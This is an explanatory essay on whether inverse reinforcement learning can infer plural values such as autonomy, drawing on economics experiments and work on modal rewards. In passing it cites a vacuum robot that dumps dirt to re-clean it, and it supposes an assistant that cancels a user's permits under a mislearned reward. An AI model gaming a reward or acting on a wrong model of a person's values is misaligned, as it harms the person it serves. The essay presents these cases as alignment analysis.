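# Can inverse reinforcement learning recover plural human values such as autonomy?

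## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what would it have to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. It usually produces one reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each situation or to each action in a situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Engineers use IRL when they cannot write the reward function down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow an example from robotics research, that of a well-scrambled egg, for which nobody has a ready formula. Economists have long worked on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Both fields assume that people make choices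 to get a high expected reward over time, and try to infer the reward from those choices.

People want pleasure, rest and company, and many also want to have options and make up their own minds. Philosophers discuss those last two wishes under the heading of autonomy. Whether IRL can recover a value like autonomy separately from the pleasure that often comes with it depends on how the inference works and on what "recover" means.

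### One drive home

A woman drives home from work every evening. At a roundabout she can take the ring road or the road along the river. Her situation, including where the car is and the traffic around it, is the state, and turning on to one of the roads is an action. The transition function gives the probability of each result of an action. If she takes the ring road, she has an 80% chance of a clear run of 18 minutes and a 20% chance of a jam that makes it 28, so the drive averages 20 minutes. The river road takes 26 minutes every evening and runs beside the water for 4 kilometres. Her policy is her pattern of choices, which is to take the river road on seven evenings in ten.

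The reward function scores the drive as it goes along. Suppose each minute at the wheel costs her 0.2 points and nothing else counts. The value function then gives the total future reward she can expect from a state. It stands at −4 when she has just joined the ring road, drops to −5.6 if she finds it jammed, and stands at −5.2 at the start of the river road. In general the value of a state, for someone who chooses as well as possible, is

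V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, P is the transition function, the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. (On a drive this short one can ignore γ.) Researchers call the whole package of states, actions, transition function and reward a Markov decision process.

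If the driver cared only about travel time, she would always take the ring road. She sometimes takes another route, so a reward function that counts only time is missing something. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to look for what is missing.

### From the driving back to the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". In Russell's fuller 1998 wording, reprinted in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the observer starts with measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the physical environment. The observer must then determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In the example of the drive home, the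 observer already knows the roads and the odds of a jam, and has to work out only the reward.

Learning an expert's reward, rather than copying the expert's actions, helps a robot act in situations the expert never faced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. If the robot has only copied "turn right at this junction", it won't know what to do at a junction the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere.

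The word "optimal" in Ng and Russell's statement causes trouble straight away. A driver who always did what was best by her own reward function would take the same road every evening, unless the two happened to tie. Most IRL work therefore adds a behavioural model, an assumption about how choices depend on reward, that leaves room for variation. The commonest is Boltzmann rationality, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state as follows: the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Written out in full,

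P(c) = exp(β U(c)) / Σ exp(β U(c′))

where U(c) is the expected utility of choice c and the sum runs over everything in the option set, the alternatives open to the person at that moment. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best every time.

This formula can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, she made a mistake on the three evenings she took the ring road. In the second, which economists prefer, she chose well on all ten evenings, but on three of them she had reasons the observer could not see, such as being late or having a headache. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about how the unseen reasons vary, both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from the fitted model which is true of her.

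With a behavioural model in hand, the standard method is a loop of five steps.

1. Choose features. The designer lists the measurable things that the reward might depend on, here the minutes of driving and the kilometres beside the river. The reward is a weighted sum of the features.
2. Guess the weights. Start with −0.2 for each minute and 0 for each kilometre of river, and hold the first one fixed to set the scale.
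3. Predict behaviour. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula puts her on the river road on 23% of evenings, which comes to an average of 0.93 kilometres of river per evening.
4. Compare. In fact she averages 2.8 kilometres. The prediction is 1.87 too low.
5. Adjust. Raise the river weight in proportion to the gap. Adding a tenth of it gives a weight of 0.19, and the predicted share of river evenings goes up to 39%.

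Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the predicted kilometres match the real ones, at a weight of about 0.51. That weight implies that a kilometre of river is worth 2.6 minutes of her time, but other pairs of weights would fit her ten evenings exactly as well.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known version of this loop in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They apply the exponential rule to whole routes, and their adjustment step is the same gap between observed and predicted feature totals. Many ways of spreading probability over routes would match the driver's totals, and "maximum entropy" means choosing the one that adds no further preferences.

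Applying the Boltzmann rule to whole routes rather than single turns matters for anyone who wants to detect a preference for having options. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. If the rule governs each turn, the lone route gets half the trips and the forking routes get a quarter each. If it governs whole routes, each gets a third. Suppose a driver splits her trips evenly between the lone route and the shared stretch. On the turn-by-turn model, she rates all three routes alike. On the whole-route model, she must like the forking routes less, since otherwise she would take them on two trips in three. From the same trips, the designer would infer either indifference or a mild dislike of the road with the fork, depending on the rule chosen.

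The method can predict the routes of real drivers. Ziebart and colleagues collected location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described routes by 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They assumed that drivers balance time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors, and combined these into a single cost function. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others from the start and destination. The predicted route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The extra weights therefore carry some information about what drivers care about, but time alone accounts for most of the overlap.

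Accurate prediction of an expert's behavior is weaker evidence than one might think that the inferred reward is right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows why. If reward is a weighted sum of features, then a policy's total reward is w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the list of feature totals the policy produces. A robot whose feature totals equal the expert's therefore gets the same reward as the expert, whatever w is. If the totals differ by at most a small amount ε, the rewards also differ by at most ε (for weights of bounded size). The paper can therefore guarantee that its algorithm does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never find that function. This guarantee is useful for building a self-driving car, but it doesn't establish what the expert values, because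 a robot can match the expert with the wrong weights. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the true reward depends on something the designer left out, the robot's performance can fall short by an amount that grows with the size of the omission.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Reward functions that people write by hand tend to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Learning the reward from people looks safer than stating it. Russell based a general proposal on this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). Its three principles, as restated in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini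 and Zaffalon, 2025), are that the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, that it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and that the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

IRL is the obvious tool for applying Russell's third principle, and this principle is where plural values become a problem for his whole scheme. If people have values that can't be inferred from their behaviour, a machine that follows Russell's principles will at best stay uncertain about them.

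Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two ways in which plain IRL does not quite fit the proposal. First, a robot that watched someone get their morning coffee and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, rather than help the person get it. Second, plain IRL assumes that the human acts as if unobserved, which rules out explaining, demonstrating and answering questions. Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a game between a human and a robot. Both are scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot acts on a probability distribution over θ, which it updates as it observes the human's actions. Because they share a score, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns.

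Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this teaching with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that concludes only that she prefers staples would then make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice shows the robot how she values the two goods relative to each other, which making two staples would not have shown. The paper proves more generally that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach. Even so, θ is a parameter within a single reward function, and in this example it sets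 only the relative value of two goods.

Language model training mostly relies on comparisons instead of demonstrations. Human labellers see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options. A demonstration shows what someone did out of everything they could have done, so the learner has to know or assume the full option set, which Zeng and colleagues count as a limitation. A comparison records both alternatives, but the labeller is judging answers that someone else put forward and, as Benavoli and colleagues object, cannot say in the usual set-up that the two are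 incomparable. Demonstrations can also be used for language models, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) derives an explicit reward from them alone. The most important point here is that both approaches describe a person's preferences with one scalar reward, as Tan and colleagues observe.

### Plural values and the senses of autonomy

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin is its best-known modern defender. Monists hold that there is only one basic value. The most familiar monists are hedonists, who hold that everything worth having is worth having for the pleasure in it. Abbeel and Ng come close to monism in a footnote, where they suggest that the true reward function in driving is perhaps "our 'personal happiness'" and that the difficulty is computing it from the state of the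 road.

A reward function with many weighted features does not necessarily represent plural values. Features such as minutes and kilometres describe roads, and a person may care about them for any number of reasons. The model contains only the rate at which one trades against another. Pluralism is compatible with such rates, since someone can hold that freedom and comfort are different things and still give up some of one for the other. A stronger claim is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which a person could always weigh them. Tan and colleagues argue that utility functions neglect this possibility. They also argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and a bare ranking of outcomes leaves out those reasons.

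Autonomy is a hard test for a value learner, partly because the word has several meanings. One is having options. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), made an adequate range of options a condition of an autonomous life. The woman at the roundabout has autonomy in this sense if there are roads she could take, whether or not she takes them.

Autonomy can also mean deciding for oneself. Raz required independence from coercion and manipulation as well as options, and a person can have options without independence. Suppose the car's navigation system picks the driver's road each evening and she can't overrule it. She is no longer choosing, even though every road is still there and the system may pick the one she would have picked.

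The remaining sense of autonomy is living by values one endorses. Harry Frankfurt's work on the will, from the early 1970s, centers on the difference between wanting something and wanting to want it. A driver may turn off at the casino every Friday, on her own initiative and with other roads open to her, yet strongly wish she were not the kind of person who does. She has options and decides for herself, but on Frankfurt's account something is still missing, because she acts on a desire she does not want to have.

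A log of the car's positions is only indirect evidence of whether she had options, whether she made the decision, and whether she endorses how she spends her Fridays. Her options depended on roads the car never took. The log may look the same whether she chose the road or someone or something else did. Her endorsement depends on her attitude to the record as a whole.

### What counts as recovering a value

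Suppose the driver has never cared about the river. She likes the river road because it has nine side streets, and on any evening she could turn off to see a friend, or for no reason at all. The ring road has no exits before hers. The observer didn't think to include side streets as a feature, and so has given the river a weight of 0.51.

The observer's model meets the weakest standard, which is predicting behavior in the same surroundings. It correctly predicts that she will take the river road on seven evenings in ten. The Pittsburgh taxi study tested this kind of prediction, using held-out trips by the same drivers on the same road network. This standard is enough for a planner who only wants to forecast traffic.

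A more demanding standard is that the model must still predict correctly when the surroundings change. If the city closes the nine side streets to cars, the model still predicts that she will use them seven evenings in ten, but she moves to the ring road. The standard is stricter the larger the change the model must handle. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a reward function for the world's roads that carries over from one destination to another. It raised the share of trips matching the suggested route by 16% to 24% over the previous system. This is a success with a modest change, since the destination moves but the roads stay the same. Economists want predictions that hold under much larger changes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. The study estimated what car owners wanted under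 the high tax, then computed what they would do under rates with no close precedent there. Such forecasts are the main reason economists give for inferring preferences, and they are hard to check until a government tries the policy.

The most demanding standard is that the model should represent why the person chose. A model can predict a choice correctly without meeting this standard, as one of Barnes's own examples shows. Google's map treated a road in Nottingham as private because there was a large gate across it, so it sent drivers on a detour. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate was almost never closed, and the IRL system learned to send them that way by placing a large positive reward on that stretch. Presumably the drivers didn't value the stretch itself. The map was wrong about where cars could go, which is a fault in the transition function, but the system compensated by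 changing the reward function. If the owner began to lock the gate, the system would keep sending drivers there until someone retrained it.

To meet this standard for the woman at the roundabout, a model would need a part that represents her being able to turn off, and that part would have to affect the model's choices the way the open side streets affect hers. The model should also correctly represent whether she wants the side streets open for their own sake or only because her friend might ring. Predicting her commute doesn't require this much detail, but the detail matters when a machine acts for her in matters where she has left no record, as Russell proposes. An assistant that had attributed her choices to a liking for the river might well find her a riverside house on a road with no side streets.

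## Do people value choosing for itself, apart from the pleasure it brings?

A driver might want the side streets open even on evenings when she would never turn off. Economists usually assume that people have no such preference. On their standard account, an option set is worth exactly as much as its best option, so an extra option adds nothing unless the person would take it. If that is right, choosing has no separate value for IRL to recover, and IRL only needs to learn how a person ranks outcomes. Several groups of economists have tested the assumption in experiments that control what choosing leads to.

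### Paying to keep a decision

People keep decisions for themselves for many reasons. They may expect to decide better than anyone else would, or they may distrust the motives of whoever would decide for them. An experimenter has to rule out these reasons before treating any remaining preference for deciding as evidence that people value choosing for itself.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether people value choosing for itself, using a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, one participant (the principal) had the right to choose between versions of a project and set how much effort went into it. More effort cost more but raised the chance of success. She could hand this right to a second participant (the agent), and she stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to do so. At that minimum, keeping the right and giving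 it away should be equally attractive to her. Each option was also a lottery, with a known chance of success and known payments to both people. In the second stage, the experimenters offered her such lotteries with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each.

Most principals put a higher price on the lottery from delegating, although they had earlier treated the two lotteries as equally good. A principal who cared only about the payments would have priced them equally. Suppose a principal prices the lottery from delegating at 115 and the lottery from keeping control at 100. In the first stage, she had refused to delegate for anything worth less than 115, even though keeping control was worth only 100 to her in money. The difference of 15 is the value she placed on making the decision herself.

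Comparing each person with herself rules out several rival explanations. Her dislike of risk and her feelings about the agent's pay affect both prices, so neither should make them differ. Overconfidence can explain little of the difference either, because effort sets the chance of success by a known rule. Regret seems harder to rule out. A principal who would blame herself if she delegated a project and it failed might also demand a very hard-working agent, and a lottery that involves no decision would not cause that fear.

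Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, addressed overconfidence directly. Participants chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular quiz question correctly and one that paid $20 if a partner answered a different question correctly. Before choosing, they had previewed each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer, according to the 2012 working paper. Anyone interested only in money should bet on whichever answer she thought more likely to be right.

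People with accurate beliefs would bet on themselves half the time. Based on their own beliefs, these participants should have done so in 56.4% of decisions, and the extra 6.4 points are overconfidence. They actually bet on themselves in 64.9%. Overconfidence cannot explain the remaining 8.5 points, and neither can an illusion of control (a false belief that one can influence the result). Both work by raising a person's estimate of her own chances, and the comparison already accounts for that estimate. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

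The effect looks real but uneven in the working paper's breakdown. Participants who saw their own two estimates on the screen as they chose bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, against a prediction of 56.3%. The 22 people who saw the questions but gave no estimates bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues think the numbers on the screen made people embarrassed to pay for control. Some overconfidence may also have returned without the numbers. Most people treated control as something with a price. When their two estimates were within ten points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, against a predicted 53.8%, and when the gap exceeded 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. But by the most cautious calculation of individual prices, only 18 of 69 people would pay anything for control, and six would pay to avoid it.

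Another possible explanation is that people know their own abilities better than a stranger's and dislike betting on the unknown. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some participants more information about the partner. With the most information, the overall effect fell to 0.4 percentage points, which seems to count against a control premium, but the average price that individuals put on control rose. These results are weak evidence either way, because that condition had 26 participants and a few of them repeatedly bet against themselves.

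These estimates may understate the desire for control. Experimenters often measure a person's confidence by having her choose, in effect, between a bet on herself and a bet on a random device. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* points out that someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of success may still prefer betting on herself to a random bet with a 70% chance. An experimenter who inferred her confidence from that choice would overestimate it. Owens and colleagues used a method of this kind, so part of what they subtracted as overconfidence may have been a desire for control.

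The control premium seems closer to a measure of how much people value self-reliance than of how much they value deciding for themselves. The participant decides in either case, since she picks the bet, and she pays the premium to have the money depend on her own answer. She may also expect to enjoy winning through her own ability, in which case she is paying for pleasure.

Later work has tried to separate the reasons people might want control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* explains much of the behaviour by a wish to have contributed to the result. It cites people who would not use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly affect its answer. A second possible motive, for which it also cites evidence, is a dislike of having others affect one's payoff. A third is that principals enjoy power over agents. *On the Roots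 of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* studied the question with participants in France and Japan. In laboratory work of this kind, people would pay to choose for themselves even when the alternative was interference from a bot, so power over another person is unlikely to be the only motive. An IRL designer who wanted to include "control" as a feature would have to decide which of these motives to measure.

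### Is a longer list better if the best item is the same?

Those experiments concern who decides. Autonomy can also mean having options, and *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people value this with 4,902 participants in ten countries. Participants compared health insurance plans for two imaginary men, alike in every way, who each needed a minor operation and four days of recovery. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, rated out of 100 for staff and for comfort. The quality of the surgery was the same at every hospital. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

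The test counts a participant as valuing freedom intrinsically if she says that one plan gives more freedom, that its best hospital is no better than the other plan's best, and that it is still the better plan. On the standard economic account, nobody should answer this way. Participants gave this combination of answers in 48% of the cases where they could have, and 85% of them did so at least once.

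The 85% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average participant had about seven chances to give the telling combination, and someone who answered the final question at random would give it at least once about 94% of the time. The individual comparisons are more convincing. In one, both plans included the same two decent hospitals, and one plan added a third, rated 20 for staff and 30 for comfort. About 3,400 participants said that the third hospital increased freedom without improving on the best option, and 49% of them still preferred the longer plan. They can't have wanted the third hospital in case the patient's tastes changed, since no sensible change of taste would make him choose it.

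The answers also varied with hospital quality, which random answers would not. Across the whole sample, 41% preferred the longer plan when the added hospital was slightly worse than the others, 36% when it was bad and 25% when it was very bad. Like the people betting on quiz questions, participants limited how much they would sacrifice for choice. Among those who saw a conflict between freedom and quality, 28% chose three good hospitals over one they thought slightly better, but only 16% chose three mediocre hospitals over one excellent one.

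Ferreira and colleagues also found the rule that best fitted each participant's answers. When participants judged which plan was better overall, the standard rule, which counts only the best hospital, was the best fit for 14% of them. Another 12% compared the best hospitals first and used the length of the list to break ties.

Participants weren't choosing a hospital for themselves, so their own regret and overconfidence probably had little effect on their answers. That distance is also the survey's main weakness, because they were judging plans for other people with no money at stake. They had also just been asked a question that made them think about freedom, and they may also have assumed that a longer list meant one of the hospitals would be close to home. Ferreira and colleagues reply that nobody would want the very bad hospital even if it were next door. They leave open whether people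 would pay for such options for themselves.

### When options are a burden

In the comparison with the very bad hospital, slightly more people preferred the shorter plan (28%) than the longer one. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that these people feared the patient would choose badly. People sometimes restrict their own choices too. In their 2023 working paper, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Séverine Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to have a tempting option taken away. In a study by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, people valued a menu less than the best item on it, perhaps because they feared picking the wrong item.

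The best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in a grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with six. The larger display attracted more passers-by, but about 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with about 30% at the smaller display. However, when Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 later experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero, with large differences between studies.

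People may still value having options despite this evidence. A shopper may find 24 jams exhausting and still object if someone else removed 18 of them. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about Le Lec and Tarroux's study, in which participants restricted their own menus. Someone who throws away her own cigarettes reduces her options without giving up any authority over her life. A person's choice between a long menu and a short one reflects the value of having options minus the trouble of dealing with them, so an observer who sees only that she picked the short menu may conclude that she doesn't care about options at all.

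### Choosing against one's own happiness

People who pay for control might do so only because they expect it to make them happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested a version of this idea by asking 2,699 people about imaginary decisions. One was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Some respondents said which option they would choose, some said which would give them a happier life or answered a similar question about their well-being, and some did both.

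People's choices matched their predictions of happiness 83% of the time. When the two differed, people favoured money more often in their choices than in their predictions. Benjamin and colleagues also asked some respondents how each option would affect other parts of life. With predicted happiness held fixed, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status did most to explain choice.

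This is probably the most direct evidence that people want control apart from the happiness they expect from it. A single question may measure happiness only roughly, so control might appear to matter only because it reflects some of the happiness that the question missed. Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey twice, weeks or months apart, to gauge this error, and their main results held up. However, the choices were imaginary, and a hedonist could still object that general questions about happiness or satisfaction don't measure how pleasant life feels from moment to moment.

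People might also be making mistakes. Some psychologists argue that people, when choosing, give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the alternative that researchers have misread what people want. The survey can't fully decide between these views, but it does rule out the simplest kind of mistake, a wrong forecast of happiness, because it compares people's choices with their own forecasts.

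Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, so a learner that assumed people pursue only happiness would get most of these decisions right. It would be wrong most often in the scenarios built to resemble what the students in the sample considered important decisions in their lives, because choice and predicted happiness agreed least often there.

### The experience machine

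Robert Nozick had posed a more extreme version of the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she could come out briefly to choose her next set of experiences. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. He suggested that people want more than pleasant experience, because they also want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would only simulate these.

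One objection is that people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story, telling students that they had been living in such a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. Close to half chose to stay. If people refused Nozick's offer only because they wanted contact with reality, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave. Some people may also refuse because they doubt that the machine would work, even though they are told it would.

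Matthew Silverstein (2000) defends hedonism by arguing that people want things other than pleasant experience, such as real achievements and real friends, because pursuing them usually brings happiness. On this view, these wants don't show what makes a life good. The argument may succeed as a defence of hedonism about well-being, but it matters less for IRL, which tries to learn what people want. If a woman came to love her independence because it once made her happy, and she now protects it even when doing so makes her less happy, a model that assumes she values only happiness will mispredict her choices.

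Nozick's experience machine is a better test of whether people value only pleasure than of whether they value autonomy. A person in the machine still chooses her experiences every two years, and she could have chosen freely to get in, but she can't affect the world while she is inside. Wanting to affect the world is related to the authorship that people seem to pay for in experiments. However, someone could refuse the machine for the sake of her children or the truth without caring about having options.

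### Which human values could a machine learn?

Suppose, then, that people's choices, their predictions of happiness and their pleasures can come apart. A machine built to learn human values has to learn from one or more of them. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, asks which would make a good target. He distinguishes four ways in which people treat things as valuable:

- Choices, including dispositions to choose.
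- Attitudes, such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good.
- Values that the brain assigns to actions and outcomes below the level of conscious thought.
- Dispositions to respond to things as rewarding, which include taking pleasure in them.

His test for a target is whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

Unlike IRL researchers, Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate tendency to treat some things as rewards when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some kinds of company are rewarding from the start, while people must learn to value books or a particular friend. These innate rewards might seem an attractive target because they are, in a sense, a person's most basic values, and all her other values depend on them and on her circumstances.

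A life high in innate reward would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Butlin compares this life with philosophers' lists of goods and finds that it is most likely to lack knowledge, achievement, the development of one's abilities, and excellence in work, play and agency. But psychologists such as Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people are naturally motivated to learn, explore and play, and some computer scientists explain part of this motivation by treating progress in learning as itself a reward. A high-reward life might then include many of the missing goods.

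Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. Reward signals arise inside the brain, so on one interpretation electrical stimulation could produce a high-reward life with nothing else in it, and such a life fails the test much as Nozick's machine does. If pleasure is the same as reward, any sufficiently pleasant life would score highly, including a simulated one. People also seem to learn values through several systems in the brain. If those systems use different reward functions, there is no single innate reward function to find, and people may not have reward functions in this sense at all.

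Standard IRL learns from choices, the first kind of value on Butlin's list, so it can detect wants that a measure of pleasure would miss. If the driver accepts a slower, duller road to keep her side streets, her choices give some evidence of that preference, even if the side streets never make her happier.

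## Can a reward function express the value of having options?

The driver's liking for side streets can influence which road she takes, but an IRL system can learn this preference only if the reward function can represent it. An ordinary reward function scores only what happens on her drive, so it leaves out options she never uses, such as a side street she could have turned into but didn't.

### What happens and what could happen

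An ordinary reward function does give some value to options. The value of a state is the value of the best action available to a person in it. If the city builds a road that is better for her than her other routes, that value rises, but if she would never take the new road, it stays the same. A street she needs only one evening in twenty still adds some value, because she uses it on that evening. Economists' standard account values option sets in the same way.

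Some definitions of reward leave out even more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines reward on outcomes alone, regardless of how they came about, and describes how a designer might infer such a reward from choice data. The reward would then be the same whether a driver picks the river road herself or her navigation system picks it for her, unless the designer counts who chose as part of the outcome.

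According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), an ordinary reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about delay. But in that setting the agent receives only a stream of observations, so its preferences can only be about what it observes. The theorem therefore does not cover a preference for roads to stay open whether or not one ever drives on them or sees them.

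Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a kind of reward that covers such wishes. They start from philosophy's distinction between categorical facts, which concern what is actually true (the Eiffel Tower is brown), and modal facts, which concern what could or must be true (someone could have painted it green). Their example of a modal instruction is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back.

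A modal reward function takes a state s, an action a and the whole transition function P, and returns a number:

R◇(s, a, P)

An ordinary reward function depends only on the state s and the action a. One of Skalse and Abate's modal rewards gives 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracts 1 point for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to the start. Whether the agent can return depends on where its actions lead, so the state alone doesn't determine whether the penalty applies.

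Skalse and Abate then prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is what they call vacuous. A vacuous modal reward depends on the transition function, but that dependence doesn't affect how it ranks policies. For example, a reward that doubled every score whenever a certain bridge was out would be vacuous, because doubling all the scores doesn't change any ranking.

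The positive half of the theorem is easy to prove. In a single environment P is fixed, so R◇(s, a, P) depends only on the state and action. We can therefore define an ordinary reward function R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, P), which gives every policy the same total as the modal reward.

The negative half of the theorem is true by definition, because "vacuous" just means that some ordinary reward gives the right ranking everywhere. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular wish, such as a driver's wish for side streets, is vacuous. To show that it isn't, we need a case where changing the roads reverses the driver's ranking of two policies without changing anything that happens under either policy. An ordinary reward can't produce that reversal, because it adds up scores for what happens, and both totals stay the same if the same things happen.

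### A town with three exits

Suppose a woman takes a holiday every year in either a town or a resort. The town gives her 5 points of pleasure and the resort gives her 7. She also adds 1 point for each other destination she could reach from there but never visits. From the town she could reach a lake, a market and a quarry, but she can't leave the resort until the holiday ends. The town is worth 5 + 3 = 8 to her and the resort is worth 7, so she picks the town.

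A learner watches her and records "town 8, resort 7". Her choices show only the gap between the scores, so we assume the learner already knows the resort is worth 7. This record is correct as long as the roads stay open, and it is the ordinary reward that Skalse and Abate's theorem guarantees for a single environment. Then the roads to the market and the quarry close.

| | Worth to her with three roads open | Worth to her with one road open | Learned reward |
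|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Resort | 7 | 7 | 7 |

She now does better at the resort, but the learned reward still ranks the town first. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, she goes to the town in 73% of years before the roads close and 27% of years afterwards, while the learner predicts 73% throughout. The closure doesn't change her holidays in the town, because she never used the roads. No ordinary reward over these states and actions can rank the town first before the closure and the resort first after it, so her wish is not vacuous.

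Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because algorithms in complicated environments rarely find the best policy and have to choose sensibly among the rest. They note that if a reward only had to make the right policy come out best, an ordinary reward could express any task that amounts to following one fixed rule of action. This weaker requirement doesn't help here, because her best choice also changes once the roads close.

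The learner wrongly includes a fact about roads in its score for a place. Of the 8 points it gives the town, 5 are for pleasure and 3 are for exits. Google's system made a similar mistake when it gave a gated road in Nottingham a large reward to explain why drivers used it.

The mistake gets worse if a machine acts on the learned reward. Suppose the woman needs a permit for each of the three roads, and an assistant planning her holiday could save her a fee worth 0.1 points by cancelling two of the permits. Under the learned reward, cancelling raises the town's value from 8 to 8.1, so the assistant cancels. The town's actual value to her falls from 8 to 6.1, and she would rather have gone to the resort.

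### Writing the exits into the state

An engineer would probably reply that the learner had a poor description of the state, which should be "in the town with three roads open" rather than "in the town". An ordinary reward function can then assign 8 to the town with three roads open, 6 to the town with one, and 7 to the resort.

This reply fully fixes the example. Skalse and Abate's theorem compares environments with the same states and actions but different transition functions. The engineer has turned the difference between environments into a difference between states. The assistant with the permits would also behave better, because cancelling two of them would now move the woman to a lower-scoring state.

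However, before any learning starts, the designer has to suspect that exits matter, which the observer of the drive home did not, and she has to know which exits are open. If the description comes from an old map, the learner will go on scoring the town at 8 after the roads have closed. Skalse and Abate make this second point about the instruction about returning to the start. Someone would have to list every state from which the start is reachable, which they regard as contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, since it is supposed to work in unknown environments.

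That complaint seems weaker against IRL because, in Russell's statement of the problem, the observer already has a model of the environment. A program could use that model to compute which exits are open. But the model would need to match the woman's own beliefs. If two roads closed overnight and she hasn't heard, she will still choose the town.

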